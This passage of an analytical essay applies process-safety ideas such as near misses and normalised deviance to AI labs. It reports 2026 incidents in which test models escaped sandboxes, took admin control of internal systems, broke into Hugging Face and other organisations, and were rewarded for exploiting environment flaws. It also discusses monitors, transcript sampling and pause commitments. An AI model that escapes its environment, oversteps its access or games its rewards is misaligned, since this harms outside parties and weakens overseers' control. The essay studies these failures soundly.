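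That is a good reason to expect very little from a poster reading "maintain a sense of vulnerability", but a weaker objection to a lab that commits itself before it comes under pressure. Kroll and colleagues give an example from the technology industry. Big internet companies employ site reliability engineers, who keep services running and work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. Once a service has used up its budget, the company can hold back new features. Leaders can usually overrule this, but they have agreed in advance to make doing so difficult, and they must hold a review afterwards. The engineers therefore don't have to persuade leaders afresh each time they want features held back.

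The analogy is imperfect because websites fail often enough for everyone to learn how much harm an outage does, while a lab would have to keep its promise about an event that nobody there has seen. Companies that design computer chips may be a closer match than websites or aircraft carriers, because they also build new things for which a mistake can be ruinous. Many have a separate team, sometimes bigger than the design team, whose job is to find bugs before release. It is harder to do that job just for show when the team's standing depends on what it finds.

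Even sincere managers may struggle to build a sense of vulnerability in an AI lab. Plant operators work beside the hazard and might be the first to die in an accident, whereas an AI disaster would probably hurt mostly people outside the lab, possibly years later. Researchers also disagree about which risks are real. And labs inherited many of their habits from universities and start-ups, which reward publishing or moving fast.

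All of this makes it unlikely that a sense of vulnerability will arise on its own, but CCPS wrote the principle for people who had stopped feeling the danger. Staff also don't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe to agree on what would make them delay a release. Outside pressure can also help. Kroll and colleagues write that nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance changed once companies saw that their survival depended on safety, and that this recognition is uneven at best in AI. If they're right, regulators and customers may have to create some of the sense of vulnerability at AI labs.

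### The cost of assuming the worst

The opposite complaint is that the principle asks for too much. If staff must assume that a catastrophe is possible whatever the evidence, they can use the assumption to justify any restriction they like. Dietterich comes close to inviting this complaint when he writes that high-reliability organisations treat "the absence of failure as a sign" of too little vigilance. Taken literally, his claim means that nothing could ever reassure anyone, because even a lack of failures would show carelessness.

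Kroll and colleagues hold a related view, but they object more to misplaced attention than to restrictions. They reject talk of risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. One of their examples is a healthcare model that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of illness. A lab's safety staff have limited hours, so time used on an imagined catastrophe leaves less for problems like that one.

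Caution has other drawbacks. A delayed model might have helped doctors or people defending computer networks. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people hear so many warnings that they stop responding. Researchers who find some rules absurdly strict may start ignoring the sensible ones too.

CCPS asks for less than the complaint supposes. In its bulletin, it tells workers to understand the full range of possible events, not only the worst case. Someone can assume that an accident is possible and still think it unlikely, and evidence about how a system works can still reassure people. A more sensible reading of Dietterich is that complicated systems nearly always have small flaws, so a search that finds none was probably a poor search. A lab could test its search by planting a few known flaws to see whether its testers find them.

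Part of the complaint still holds, because the principle doesn't say when to stop. Navaie wants the evidence for safety to become stricter as the possible harm grows, which is sensible but doesn't specify how strict. Commercial aviation has a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie thinks a similar number wouldn't mean much for AI, because developers lack the accident data and well-defined failures that aviation's target is based on, so someone at the lab still has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

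### Shorter tests for a sixth model

A hypothetical lab has released five models without serious harm, after testing each for six weeks. It proposes to test the sixth for two weeks. Its managers point out that the tests have never stopped a release and that a competitor is about to launch. A lab that followed the principle would ask some questions before shortening the tests, several adapted from those Jones and colleagues wrote for plants.

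- Would the case for two weeks survive if nobody were allowed to mention the five clean releases? Five successes rule out very little, even if all the models were alike.
- What nearly went wrong with the first five? If a user got past the safeguards and then gave up, that was a near miss.
- Is the sixth model more capable than the fifth, or does it have new tools? If it is a smaller sibling of a model that the lab has tested thoroughly, a shorter test may be fine. The EU's code allows for this, according to a talk on FAR.AI's website, *The EU Code of Practice*: a developer that demonstrates the safety of its largest model has few specific things left to do for smaller ones with similar safeguards.
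- Which tests would the lab drop, and what did they find last time? Staff can go back through the old results and see whether a two-week version would have caught the same problems.
- Would the lab have accepted two weeks a year ago? If not, what has changed apart from the record?
- Do worried testers have to prove that the model is dangerous, or do the managers have to show that two weeks is enough? And can anyone who isn't responsible for the launch date say no?

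Good answers might still justify cutting the testing to two weeks. The lab may have automated the slow parts and be running the same tests on more computers, and so lose very little. Or the short version might catch 80% of unmasked dangerous models where the long one caught 90%. By the table above, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous would then rise from about 1% to about 2% if no dangerous models mask. If half of them do, neither version can settle whether a model is dangerous, and the cut makes little difference.

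Whether one percentage point is worth four weeks depends on how bad the harm would be and what users lose by waiting. It may also depend on whether a less careful competitor would take the lab's place. Two managers who take the danger seriously could disagree about all of these.

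## Do the labs behave as if a catastrophe could happen to them?

Leaders of AI labs often talk about catastrophe. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause work on the most capable models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they would stop only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms everyone could verify.

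Most of CCPS's self-examination questions concern what an organisation does rather than what it says. Nobody seems to have asked an AI lab these questions, so applying them here is an analogy. Outsiders also see little of a lab's conduct beyond what the company publishes, what somebody leaks, and failures serious enough for another company to notice.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models broke out of the isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

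Breaking into one company is a long way from the catastrophes that labs warn about, although it involved models escaping their developer's control. The weeks before the breach say more about OpenAI's sense of vulnerability. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a model working through a long task by itself) exchanging messages with other agents through shared internal software. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
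- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the shared software out of service. Responders found the next day that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
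- On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, and a day later it connected this to the breach.

On 27 June, the on-call staff faced almost exactly the choice that Jones and colleagues describe: whether to treat an alarm as a near miss or as an ordinary reading. In their defence, a hacking test is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI responded much faster on 5 July, but its response resembled NASA's habit of repairing tiles between flights. The company repaired the software and restarted the tests within about two days, while the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI now accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

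OpenAI's training had a version of the same fault. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), some models received a positive reward in training after solving a task by exploiting a weakness in their environment. The training process was therefore scoring near misses as successes. Because a reward makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely, this affected the models themselves as well as the people watching them.

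OpenAI did take stronger precautions, but only after an accident. It then immediately tightened controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", and by late August it had paused some model work and delayed the release of its Astra model. It is also deciding in advance which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test, and it is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. These tools would reverse the default of 27 June, when the test kept running unless somebody made a case for stopping it. Several of these measures were still plans in August.

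Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report (Fortune, 2026). METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI labs therefore now have at least the beginnings of an accident record to learn from, though these accidents are much smaller than the refineries'.

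### Anthropic looks for the same weakness

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

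The tests ran in an outside partner's environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic considers this mainly an operational failure, and points out that its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. An older model also identified its target as real but continued.

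The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had gone about three months without knowing of them. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. The search covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Finding nothing in a sample was therefore weak evidence that nothing had happened, much as a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

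Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. It also added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. By that date, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another case, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests.

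Anthropic's actions in April, before it knew of any of this, are more relevant to a sense of vulnerability. It decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because new environments were arriving faster than its systems could check them. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments.

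This is probably the best public example of a lab giving up something valuable because it was uneasy. But the evidence is Anthropic's own account, written after its models had broken into other people's systems. The company also admits that the effort did not cover testing, "third-party evaluations above all", and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms.

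In August Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block misuse, that it had missed for eleven months. This case is closer to Bhopal, where safety equipment stood idle while the plant ran normally. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the gap and the company's decision to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A lab that wanted only to reassure people probably wouldn't have published either.

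### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their scores. One of the six areas, "existential safety", covers a company's plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control.

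| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. It recommends that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

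The companies' reasons mostly concern competitors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy now presents its more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, with the caveat that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic does want a binding, verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic's business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

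These reasons look more like schedule pressure, which CCPS puts under a separate lesson, than normalization of deviance. NASA relaxed its standard because foam had done no serious harm, whereas none of these reasons is that nothing has gone wrong so far. A lab could be frightened of a catastrophe and still weaken its promise because it thinks a less careful company would get there first, and it might be right. But a lab that had stopped worrying could give the same reason, and the two would look alike from outside. Costly precautions that rivals haven't matched, such as those Anthropic took in April, are better evidence that a lab is still worried than the reason it gives.

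A gradual lowering of standards is harder to detect when the standards are vague. The reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and a company can reinterpret a qualitative threshold without changing its wording.

There are reasons to discount the grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the July disclosures or the pauses that followed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long argued for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add their own controls. A panel less worried about AI risk might well have given higher marks. The weakened promises would be harder to dispute, since anyone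 can compare a policy's old and new versions.

### Acting before the harm is proved

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let only selected organisations use it. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, and according to the Future of Life Institute it had found thousands of them, in nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic acted before anyone had caused a disaster with the model, which is roughly what the Columbia investigators wanted from NASA. But its caution had limits. In June Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension on national security grounds.

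Anthropic's policy has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The company meets it when it can "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and when AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In August, the public version of the company's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

METR had access to the private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a statement from that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)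 agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

When an estimate is this uncertain, a lab's conclusion depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was by then probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. One of its measures, a combined score on many benchmarks, was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If future estimates had proportionally similar intervals, worried staff who had to prove that the pace of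 progress had doubled would need an estimate of about 2.5 to bring the bottom of the interval up to 2. Managers who had to prove that it hadn't doubled would need an estimate below about 1.35. An estimate between those values would prove neither, so the lab would fall back on its default assumption.

Anthropic's policy avoids part of this problem by counting expected as well as observed progress, and the company used that provision in November. In its first share filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amended version on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November it amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

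So Anthropic acted before there was proof, though it had some prompting. METR had published its findings five days earlier. On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, had argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose their risks.

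It isn't clear yet what the decision changes. The policy calls for detailed records of important development work, and for AI systems that watch both staff and other AI systems for suspicious behaviour. It also calls for more security research and closer testing of models. None of the plans Zinner describes would slow the research. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and it hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision.

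### Looking at culture from outside

A company's culture is harder to observe than its decisions. The Future of Life Institute assesses it by looking at rules on whistleblowing and the treatment of people who speak up. Its reviewers thought that Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. These findings are useful because the worried engineers at NASA could do so little.

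A December 2025 study of labs' safety frameworks includes a criterion for risk culture, but it scores only the written documents, so a lab can score better than its daily practice merits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to assessing what labs do. Its measure on a "healthy risk culture" suggests checking whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and whether they actually use the internal reporting channels. Use of the channels may be the safer guide, since surveys can mislead, as the one on Snorre A did.

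METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic is the closest yet to the outside look at culture that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed in January 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment. The Telos consultants talked to far more people at Texas City and asked them directly about safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker terms. It relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

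Some labs plan to give outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements with outside assessors in November. Reuters reported that six companies, including these two, have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

People with that kind of access could see from ordinary records how long an alert waited, who closed it and why, which warnings reviewers dismissed, and whether anybody cut a test short as a launch approached. An assessor reading OpenAI's logs in late June might have asked why the hacking test was still running. Records won't show what senior managers privately believe or what they settle in conversation, and staff may be more careful while an assessor is around. An internal safety team would hear more of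 those conversations, but it may have to contradict the people it works for.

Independence is a problem for outside testers too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days with a new model, down from weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says labs grant access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". This gives testers some reason to phrase bad news gently. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data.
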